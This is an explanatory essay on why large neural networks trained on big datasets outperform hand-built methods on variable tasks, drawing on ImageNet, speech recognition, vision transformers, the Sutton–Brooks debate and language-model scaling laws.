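# Why deep learning on large datasets outperforms other methods on highly variable tasks

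## Which tasks are highly variable, and what does deep learning compete with?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which a computer learns rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. It uses artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers and often billions of adjustable numbers. Since about 2012, large networks trained on very large datasets have replaced hand-built and smaller statistical methods in speech recognition, computer vision and language processing. Older methods remain competitive elsewhere. Decision trees still perform well on tables of records, and engineers still compute airflow over a wing by solving the equations of physics.

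The usual explanation for this split is variability. In a high-variability task, inputs differ in many ways at once, come from many unlike subgroups, or carry much noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, may show any chair, from any side, in any light, half hidden by a table. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, an early case for deep networks, argued that a task's difficulty depends more on how much its inputs vary than on how many dimensions they have. In their example, the letter W slides sideways across a small image, and any pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A capital U and a capital O in the same place share more pixels than two U's a few pixels apart, so a program that compares images pixel by pixel will confuse the letters.

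### Five things that "variability" can mean

Nuisance variation covers every difference between inputs that leaves the right answer unchanged. Someone searching holiday photographs for a friend wants to find her whatever she wears, wherever she stands and whichever camera took the picture. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave this example to Communications of the ACM in 2018. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance for an input x with right answer y as a variable n that affects x but carries no information about y. This is written I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When the answers are discrete classes, the input can always be written as x = f(y, n), meaning that the answer and the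 nuisances together determine it. Recognition then means recovering y and discarding n. In the extended Yale B collection of faces, a test case in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018), y is the identity of one of 38 people and n is one of 50 lighting conditions.

Heterogeneity means that one dataset contains many different subgroups, a large number of them rare. For example, a family doctor sees hundreds of colds in a winter and one case of a disease she has only read about. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of subgroups whose frequencies have a long tail. A dataset of n examples will then contain some subgroups exactly once and miss others. Subgroups with a frequency near 1/n together make up enough of the data that a learner loses accuracy by ignoring them. One good rule for ignoring light works for every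 face in the collection, but a rare disease may need its own rule.

Label noise means wrong labels on training examples, such as a photograph of a wolf labelled "husky". Feldman's theory implies that a learner must memorise the labels of rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this work, notes that the result assumes a low noise rate. The learner cannot reliably tell a correctly labelled rare case from a mistake, since both appear as a single example with an unexpected label. Memorising such examples therefore helps a method handle heterogeneity but makes it vulnerable to label noise.

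Irreducible error, which statisticians also call the Bayes error, is the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the inputs do not determine the outcome. For example, nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss from a photograph of the coin. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the example of an image that two people label differently. Whether this is irreducible error or label noise is a matter of judgement, since one of the people may be wrong or the image may not settle the matter. Irreducible error also depends on which inputs are available. A forecaster who knows only the date can say little about tomorrow's rain, but a barometer removes part of the error that looked irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that extra inputs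 can separate classes that overlapped before, but also make the model harder to fit, so that it needs more data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use, as when someone who learned to drive in a quiet town in summer has to drive in a snowy city. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes label shift, in which some answers become more or less common but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same. For example, influenza has the same symptoms in January as in June, but far more people have it in January. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes between new domains, such as tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, and changes in the proportions of familiar subgroups. One network in the paper, which classifies land use from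 satellite images, scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

Success on one of these problems is poor evidence of success on another. Koh and colleagues cite networks that handled artificially corrupted images but failed on images from a different dataset. They also cite a technique that made networks more robust on a standard vision dataset but less robust on satellite imagery.

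### Why nobody can list the cases

Suppose that ten factors affect a photograph, such as the angle, the light and the background, and that each can take only five values. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. A programmer writing one rule per second around the clock would need 113 days to cover them, and an eleventh factor would increase that to about a year and a half. Real factors take more than five values. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) count 13 settings in a simplified computer rendering of a single object. Allowing 1,000 values for each gives 10³⁹ images.

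A partial remedy is to add altered copies of the training examples, such as darker, rotated or cropped versions. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) notes that the network then learns to connect each variation it has seen with the right answer, so it becomes robust only to limited forms of the nuisance variation.

The number of possible combinations is as much a problem for learning from examples as for writing rules, as Yuille and Liu concluded. They expected deep networks to do well on medical images, where the pancreas always lies near the duodenum and context varies little, but thought that unconstrained scenes would require exponentially large datasets. Deep networks are now used far more widely than this suggested, and users prompt a single model for almost any task. But the number of combinations has not changed, so any learner that succeeds on such tasks has seen only a tiny fraction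 of the possible cases and must be exploiting some structure in them. For example, if the ten factors act separately and a learner can master each on its own, it has 50 values to learn instead of 9.8 million combinations.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand object names. The numbers w are called parameters, or weights. The network is made of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A layer is a row of units whose outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and depth is the number of layers. Lower layers compute simple features that higher layers combine. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the network forms its own internal description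 of the input, which is called feature learning.

Training starts from random weights and n examples with known answers. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from the answer, and the training loss is the average over the examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The computer works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

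w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the examples, because using all of them each time would take too long. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Settings that the engineer must choose, such as η or the number of layers, are called hyperparameters, and searching for good values is called tuning.

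A low training loss doesn't by itself show that a network will work on new examples. A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, including the answers, and then fail on new ones. This is called overfitting, and theorists long expected it to ruin large networks. Boaz Barak explains the classical argument in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* on Windows on Theory. A small family of functions may contain nothing close to the truth (bias), while a large family needs more examples to narrow down the choice (variance), so an intermediate size is best. Large networks turned out to overfit much less than this argument suggested.

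To measure performance on new cases, researchers set aside a test set that plays no part in training. They usually tune on a separate validation set, because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The University of Cambridge course notes *Dataset splitting* describe a student whose method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method, and who then considers changing a setting. If the student keeps changing settings and retesting, luck alone may close the four-item gap.

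Few networks now start from random weights on each new task. Pretraining means first training a network on a broad body of data, often without human labels. Without labels, the network can learn by filling in a hidden part of an image or predicting the next word of a text. A second stage fits the network to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. Yuille and Liu give an early example. Networks had failed to locate objects in PASCAL, a modest image collection, until researchers started with the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, which is almost a hundred times larger. A foundation model is a network pretrained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Zero-shot use means applying the model to a new task or dataset without further training on that task or dataset, as when a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to sort complaints by department.

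### The competing methods

Every learning method needs some built-in assumptions. Bengio and LeCun cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that any method does badly on some distribution of data. We can therefore sort methods by what their designers build in and what is learned from the data.

With hand-written rules, an expert supplies everything and nothing is learned from data. An expert can instead design features φᵢ, such as the number of times "free" occurs in an e-mail, and a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) then learns only their weights wᵢ. A kernel method uses a similarity measure K, fixed before training, to compare each new input with the stored examples xᵢ. It computes f(x) = b + Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) and learns the coefficients αᵢ and the constant b. Bengio and LeCun call the usual versions little more than template matchers, and the number of templates they need can grow exponentially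 with the number of independent ways in which a letter or an object can change. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Each tree applies a chain of tests to single columns of a table ("is income above 30,000?"), so the method relies on columns that mean something on their own. It learns which tests to apply and where to set the thresholds.

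Statistical forecasting extends a series of past values, such as monthly sales. It assumes that a level, trend or seasonal pattern will persist, and estimates a few numbers from the series. Physical simulation builds in the physical laws, usually as partial differential equations, which relate rates of change in space and time. It needs a description of the starting state but few or no training examples, and a coarser grid makes it faster but less accurate. Program search builds in a programming language and a preference for short programs, and must find a program that reproduces the examples. Bengio and LeCun use this idea in a thought experiment about parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, but a very short program can compute it, so a learner that favours short programs would need few examples.

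Deep networks build in comparatively little beyond a layered structure and sometimes a pattern of connections suited to images. They learn the features as well as the weights on them. In 1992 the statisticians and neuroscientists Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat judged this a mistake for hard perceptual problems and held that important properties must be "built-in or 'hard-wired'". Barak calls their verdict completely wrong in hindsight. Their reasoning still partly holds where examples are scarce, since a method does not have to learn from data what has been correctly built in.

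### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should have the same task data, preferably in several amounts, because the ranking can reverse at a break-even point, the amount of data at which one method's error falls to the other's. Pretraining complicates this. Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that nobody outside the developer can control what data a web-trained model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. His remedy is to train every model further on the same task data before testing. This equalises preparation among pretrained models, but they still have an advantage over a decision tree trained on a single spreadsheet, so a comparison with one should disclose the pretraining as part of the method.

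Tuning effort matters as much. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, notes that a new method can look better than it is when its rivals did not go through the same selection procedure. In image classification with few examples, *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found that a properly tuned plain network beat the published scores of plain networks by large margins, while retuning changed the scores of newer methods much less. Earlier researchers had apparently tuned their own methods and left the baseline on default settings suited to large datasets. Even when all methods get the same tuning budget, the size of that budget can change their ranking, as Dodge and colleagues found for several language models in *Show Your Work* (2019). *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, likewise reports that deep networks caught up with gradient-boosted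 trees under larger time budgets, with several tuned versions combined.

For physical simulation, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, require that machine learning be compared with an efficient conventional solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. Without matching accuracy or running time, the same solver would count as far faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one. They examined 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods on equations from fluid mechanics and related fields, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the conventional solver did better in seven.

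Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found similar errors in their own work. Their program, Orcetra, tries many models on a table of data and keeps the best. It seemed to win on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established tools, but it had chosen models by their test scores and had run for a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second budget. They then repeated part of the experiment, selecting models on validation data, enforcing the time limit and giving each tool an equal share of the machine. On the datasets they reran, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing models by their test scores accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

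Comparisons must also use the same held-out cases and the same measure of error, and the same distribution shift if the method will face one. Even then, absolute scores are a poor guide to performance on other datasets. Hardt reports that accuracy on one image dataset does not predict accuracy on another, though the ranking of models usually carries over. He does not extend this finding to benchmarks that rank language models by averaging many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

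## How did large networks overtake hand-built methods in speech, vision and language?

More data changed the ranking of methods before deep networks were among them. Around 2000, researchers in language processing usually compared their methods on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, collected a billion. They hid words that writers often confuse, such as "weather" and "whether", and the program had to use the surrounding text to choose the right one. Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the extra examples by hand.

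They trained four simple learners on growing portions of the text and tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal. Average accuracy across ten groups of confusable words rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training text and was still rising at a billion words. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% with a million words to 90.2% with a billion.

Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the ranking of the learners changed as the training data grew. The simplest learner just picks the word that appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words in its training data. It was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion, probably because two neighbouring words contain only so much information. Yet with ten million words, it outperformed every other learner trained on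 one million.

Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful word that was missing from the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the features the researchers had chosen did not contain enough information to determine the answer. More text could not fix those errors because they required better features, which in 2001 people had to design by hand.

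### ImageNet in 2012

In vision, a network that learned its own features beat programs that used hand-designed features in a public contest. The contest, held annually from 2010, used about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. Every group trained on the same images and was tested on the same hidden images. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right category was not among a program's five best guesses.

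Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, describe a network with 60 million parameters in eight layers. Five of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that detects an ear in one corner can also detect an ear in any other. On the 2010 test images, the network's top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. That method used SIFT, a hand-designed description of the edges around a point in the image, and combined these descriptions into a summary called a Fisher vector.

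A variant of the network won the 2012 competition with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's error as 16.4%, which still leaves a gap of about ten points. The runner-up also used Fisher vectors with linear classifiers on top, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition. The organisers call 2012 a turning point, but note that engineered methods based on Fisher vectors continued to develop and perform strongly until 2014.

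Later networks cut the winning error rate to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* treats the contest as over because the organisers retired the classification track after 2017.

### Speech: from the pipeline to the web

Speech recognition changed more gradually. At the start of the 2010s, a speech recogniser was a pipeline of parts that engineers tuned separately. One part extracted features from the sound, another matched them to speech sounds, a third contained the pronunciation of each word, and a language model estimated how likely each sentence was. Many of these parts did not work well for another language or in a noisier room. By 2015 most leading systems used a deep network in at least one part of the pipeline.

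*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, replaced most of the speech recognition pipeline with a single network. The network takes in a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and outputs letters. The recordings had no marks showing where each letter begins, so the loss function adds up the probabilities of all the ways to align the correct transcript with the sound. A separate language model still helped choose the final text. Much the same design learned Mandarin, with Chinese characters in place of letters.

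The English system trained on 11,940 hours of speech, with artificial noise added to 40% of the utterances. The standard measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On a development set of mostly read speech, a mid-sized version of the network had an error rate of 29.2% after training on 120 hours, 13.8% after 1,200 and 8.5% after 12,000. On a noisy version of the set, the rates were 51.0%, 23.0% and 13.6%.

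Amodei and colleagues compared the final system with its predecessor and with paid human transcribers. On clean audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, it made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers (5.3% against 5.8%). But on speech recorded in real noise, such as on a bus or in a café, its error rate was 21.8% against their 11.8%, and it also made more errors than they did on European accents. Amodei and colleagues did not test a hand-built pipeline on the same data, so these results show how much the extra data and the larger network helped, but cannot by themselves show that one network beats a pipeline.

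They also suspected that speech systems could improve little more on clean read speech without adapting to the particular recordings. Within seven years the best error rate on the same LibriSpeech test had fallen to 1.4%. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) cite this figure in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* and explain why it misled people. Networks trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. A person takes the LibriSpeech test with little or no practice on that collection, while the network has trained on hours of speech from it, so their scores measure different abilities.

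OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. This is called weak supervision, because nobody had checked the transcripts one by one. The researchers used a standard network design so that any gain would come from the data. They then tested Whisper zero-shot, meaning without further training, on existing speech datasets.

Radford and colleagues mainly compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on that dataset, but on the other test sets wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On Common Voice, for example, the rates were 29.9% and 9.0%. Before scoring, a program removed harmless differences of spelling and format from both systems' output. Radford and colleagues developed this program partly by looking at Whisper's mistakes, and they warn that it may favour Whisper's style.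 Any such bias is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, since the two systems had the same error rate on LibriSpeech after the same processing.

Both of these systems are large neural networks, so the comparison tests the breadth of the training data. Specialised training could still win where there was a lot of task data. On one multilingual test with only ten hours of training speech per language, Whisper had an error rate of 7.3%, against 9.7% for the best network trained on the task. On another test, with about ten times as much training speech, the specialised networks won, with an error rate of 8.1% against Whisper's 13.6%. The break-even point for this kind of task may therefore lie between the two amounts, although Radford and colleagues suspect that the winners had also been pretrained on similar recordings.

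Whisper's accuracy gains from more audio shrank as the dataset grew. Increasing the training data for a medium-sized model from about 3,400 hours to 54,000 cut its average English error rate from 30.5% to 10.9%. Using the full dataset, more than twelve times as large, lowered the rate only to 9.9%. The gains may have slowed because the model was too small, because its training was too short, or because English recognition was close to human level. In a test on 25 recordings, professional transcribers were less than one percentage point better than Whisper.

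*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey, presents Whisper as the most prominent example of weak supervision and concludes that large, diverse datasets can be a powerful substitute for carefully curated ones.

### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

By then, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, had turned this history into a general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts from the falling price of computation, which makes far more computing power available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

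Sutton claims that, historically, building human knowledge into a method has always helped in the short term, but that progress has then leveled off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the method and makes it harder to scale up. He says the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that uses more computation, through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

He gives four examples:

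- In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning then went further in the same direction.
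- In vision, researchers dropped edges, geometric shapes and SIFT features in favour of deep networks.

Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because such things are endlessly complex. They should build only general methods that can discover this complexity. He admits that human knowledge and heavy computation need not conflict in principle, but his advice depends on his view that they do in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

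The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved elsewhere rather than gone away. People had designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture and training procedure for each problem, and they put their knowledge into the training set and its labels. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. He also wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

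The speech systems partly support his view. Amodei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to discard bad transcripts, which cut the transcript error rate in their raw data from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the examples. The Whisper team wrote rules to remove transcripts that other speech recognisers had produced. For example, a person is very unlikely to write a transcript entirely in capitals. Even so, most of Whisper's supposed 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data was English that the language identification program had mislabelled.

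But these rules don't describe how speech works. A pronunciation dictionary records how people say the words of one language, while a rule against all-capital transcripts applies to any language that has capitals. So people still do a lot of the work, as Brooks claims, but less of it involves encoding the kind of knowledge about the task that Sutton wanted researchers to leave out.

### Taking convolution out of the network

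Brooks also predicted that learning would take "many orders of magnitude" more computation if a network had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. The following year, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) came close to testing this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They removed most of the built-in knowledge about images from a network and compared it with convolutional networks on datasets of very different sizes.

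The vision transformer is a version of the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had designed for translating text. It cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A picture of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 picture with 16 by 16 patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector for the patch's position.

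The patches then exchange information through a step called attention. From each patch i the network computes three further vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The new description of patch i is a weighted average of the values of all the patches:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores for each patch into positive weights that add up to one. Any patch in an attention layer can draw on any other from the start, whereas a unit in a convolutional layer only receives input from its immediate neighbourhood. The position vectors initially hold no information about which patches are next to each other, so the network has to learn the layout of a picture from examples.

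Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained two sizes of the network on three datasets and then trained each version further on ImageNet. The largest dataset, JFT, belongs to Google and is not public. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly with its first guess.

| Pretraining dataset | Images | Base network (86 million parameters) | Large network (307 million parameters) |
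|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and convolutional networks beat both. The transformers overtook the convolutional networks when trained on larger datasets.

The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so the researchers also trained on random subsets of JFT alone, keeping the settings the same. They compared a small transformer with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs about as much computation. The transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A pair of larger networks showed the same reversal.

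With all of JFT available, transformers needed roughly two to four times less computation than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy, whereas Brooks had expected computation to rise. One transformer, for example, reached 87.1% on ImageNet with less than half the computation that a convolutional network needed for 87.2%. But transformers had to be trained on tens of millions of labelled pictures before they caught up, so Brooks was right about anyone who has only a million.

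A further comparison shows that the built-in knowledge lost its value as the networks grew. The researchers put a convolutional front end on some of the transformers. Among small networks, one of these hybrids reached 84.9% with less than half the computation of a plain transformer that reached 84.2%. Among the largest ones, a hybrid and a plain transformer both reached 87.1% with nearly the same amount of computation.

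The plain network had apparently learned some of what engineers would otherwise have built in. After training, patches close together in the picture had similar position vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. When the researchers gave the network two-dimensional coordinates from the start, accuracy did not improve. Removing all information about position lowered accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

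The best transformer led by only small margins on ImageNet. It scored 88.6%, compared with 87.5% for the best convolutional network that was also pretrained on JFT with labels, and about 88.5% for a third network that used JFT without its labels. The transformer's design also kept some assumptions about images, for example by cutting them into square patches.

### Which successes the history includes

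Only the 2012 ImageNet result compares a large network directly with engineered features on the same task. Banko and Brill used no deep networks, Deep Speech 2 was compared with its predecessor and with people, and Whisper and the vision transformer were compared with other networks. Together these studies are good evidence that more data favours methods with fewer built-in assumptions, but weaker evidence of how large the advantage over a well-tuned hand-built system would be in general.

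Sutton's examples also relied more on human knowledge than he suggests. In notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested non-expert outsider, counts Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions per second, but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

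The later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win. Nielsen asks how long that takes. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. Someone choosing a method for the next five years needs to know whether the data and computing power for the general method will arrive in that time, and Sutton's essay doesn't explain how to predict this.

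Nielsen also objects that Sutton takes his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision, all fields where the general method won. Nobody builds a pocket calculator by training a network to add, and even if a language model writes the calculator's code, that code still uses ordinary arithmetic. In factoring large whole numbers, Nielsen adds, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster computers. One could argue that these are not problems of artificial intelligence, but if that term covers only problems that explicit rules handle badly, it is no surprise that learning does better on them.

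Speech, vision and language also had a huge supply of examples already labelled for another purpose, which many tasks lack. Edited text shows which word is right in each context, and videos on the internet often come with captions. Banko and Brill warned in 2001 that very few problems have free labels on this scale. Pretraining on unlabelled data has since reduced the need for labels, but a hospital with 300 cases of a rare disease still cannot collect a million more.

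Nielsen quotes two researchers who suggest where built-in knowledge still helps. The physicist Kyle Cranmer reports that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of computing how particles interact, are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when the network has the symmetries of physics built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and thinks that Sutton's lesson applies more "where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically". For example, nobody has managed to write down exactly what makes something look like a chair, whereas a physicist can write down a symmetry exactly in one line.

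## How much does each increase in data and model size buy?

Sutton's advice is easier to follow if people can predict how much a larger dataset or network will help before they pay for it. Researchers use scaling laws to predict this. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the models' errors and extend it to sizes they have not tried.

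### Learning curves in four domains

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they trained leading networks on random subsets of one dataset, each about twice as large as the one before. For each subset they looked for the network size that did best on a fixed validation set. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

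In all four domains, the error followed a power law, ε(m) = c·m^(−b), where m is the number of training examples and c and b are fitted constants. Increasing the data tenfold therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−b), whether you start with a thousand examples or a million. The table gives the measured exponents and the error reductions they imply. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Task | Measure | Exponent b | Reduction from ten times the data |
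|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translating German into English | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Recognising speech | Character error rate | 0.299 | 50% |
| Classifying images | Share of wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 51% |

At these rates, halving the image error takes about nine times as much data, and halving the word-prediction loss takes about 39,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, and the exponent depends on the measure. For the same image networks, it was 0.309 when scored on the first guess and 0.488 when scored on the best five guesses.

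The power law holds only in the middle of a learning curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. As data increases, irreducible error and wrong labels must eventually stop further improvement, although Hestness and colleagues did not reach that point on any real task. A network of fixed size levels off earlier. One speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

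A better design lowered the curve of loss against data size but did not make it steeper. Two different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two designs for speech. Changing the training algorithm cut the character-prediction loss by about 5% at every data size. That curve is so shallow that getting the same 5% cut from more data would take about 1.7 times as much text.

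### A case where the architecture mattered

All of those language models were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mainly trained transformers. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

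They measured cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

When nothing else limited the model, the loss fell by 16% with each tenfold increase in parameters (a power law with exponent −0.076), by 20% with each tenfold increase in data (exponent −0.095) and by 11% with each tenfold increase in well-allocated compute (exponent −0.050). The shape of a transformer made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size.

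Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on the same text in passages of the same length. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens. This is probably because attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier token directly, while an LSTM must have kept the relevant detail in its memory and can easily lose, for example, a name that appeared once, 800 tokens earlier. The earlier study compared recurrent networks only with one another, so its finding that design only shifts the curve doesn't cover the difference between LSTMs and transformers.

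### The formula for size and data together

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mostly to train larger models. For ten times more compute, they recommended increasing model size by a factor of 5.5 and training data by a factor of only 1.8. Developers then built models with 175 to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run. A loss measured partway through such a run is too high because the small final steps are still to come, which made shorter training look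 less useful than it is. The earlier models were also mostly smaller. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the 2022 study also differed in counting the embeddings as parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

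They summarised their results in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible error, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Their published constants turned out to be wrong. The formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and their two other methods also pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The reported uncertainty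 was also far too small: an interval that narrow would have needed over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted 115 points from the paper with a different tool and likewise found an interval more than forty times wider than reported. Both refits support growing size and data equally. The corrected formula is

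L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The next table applies it to a model with a billion parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.357 | 0.066 | 2.240 |
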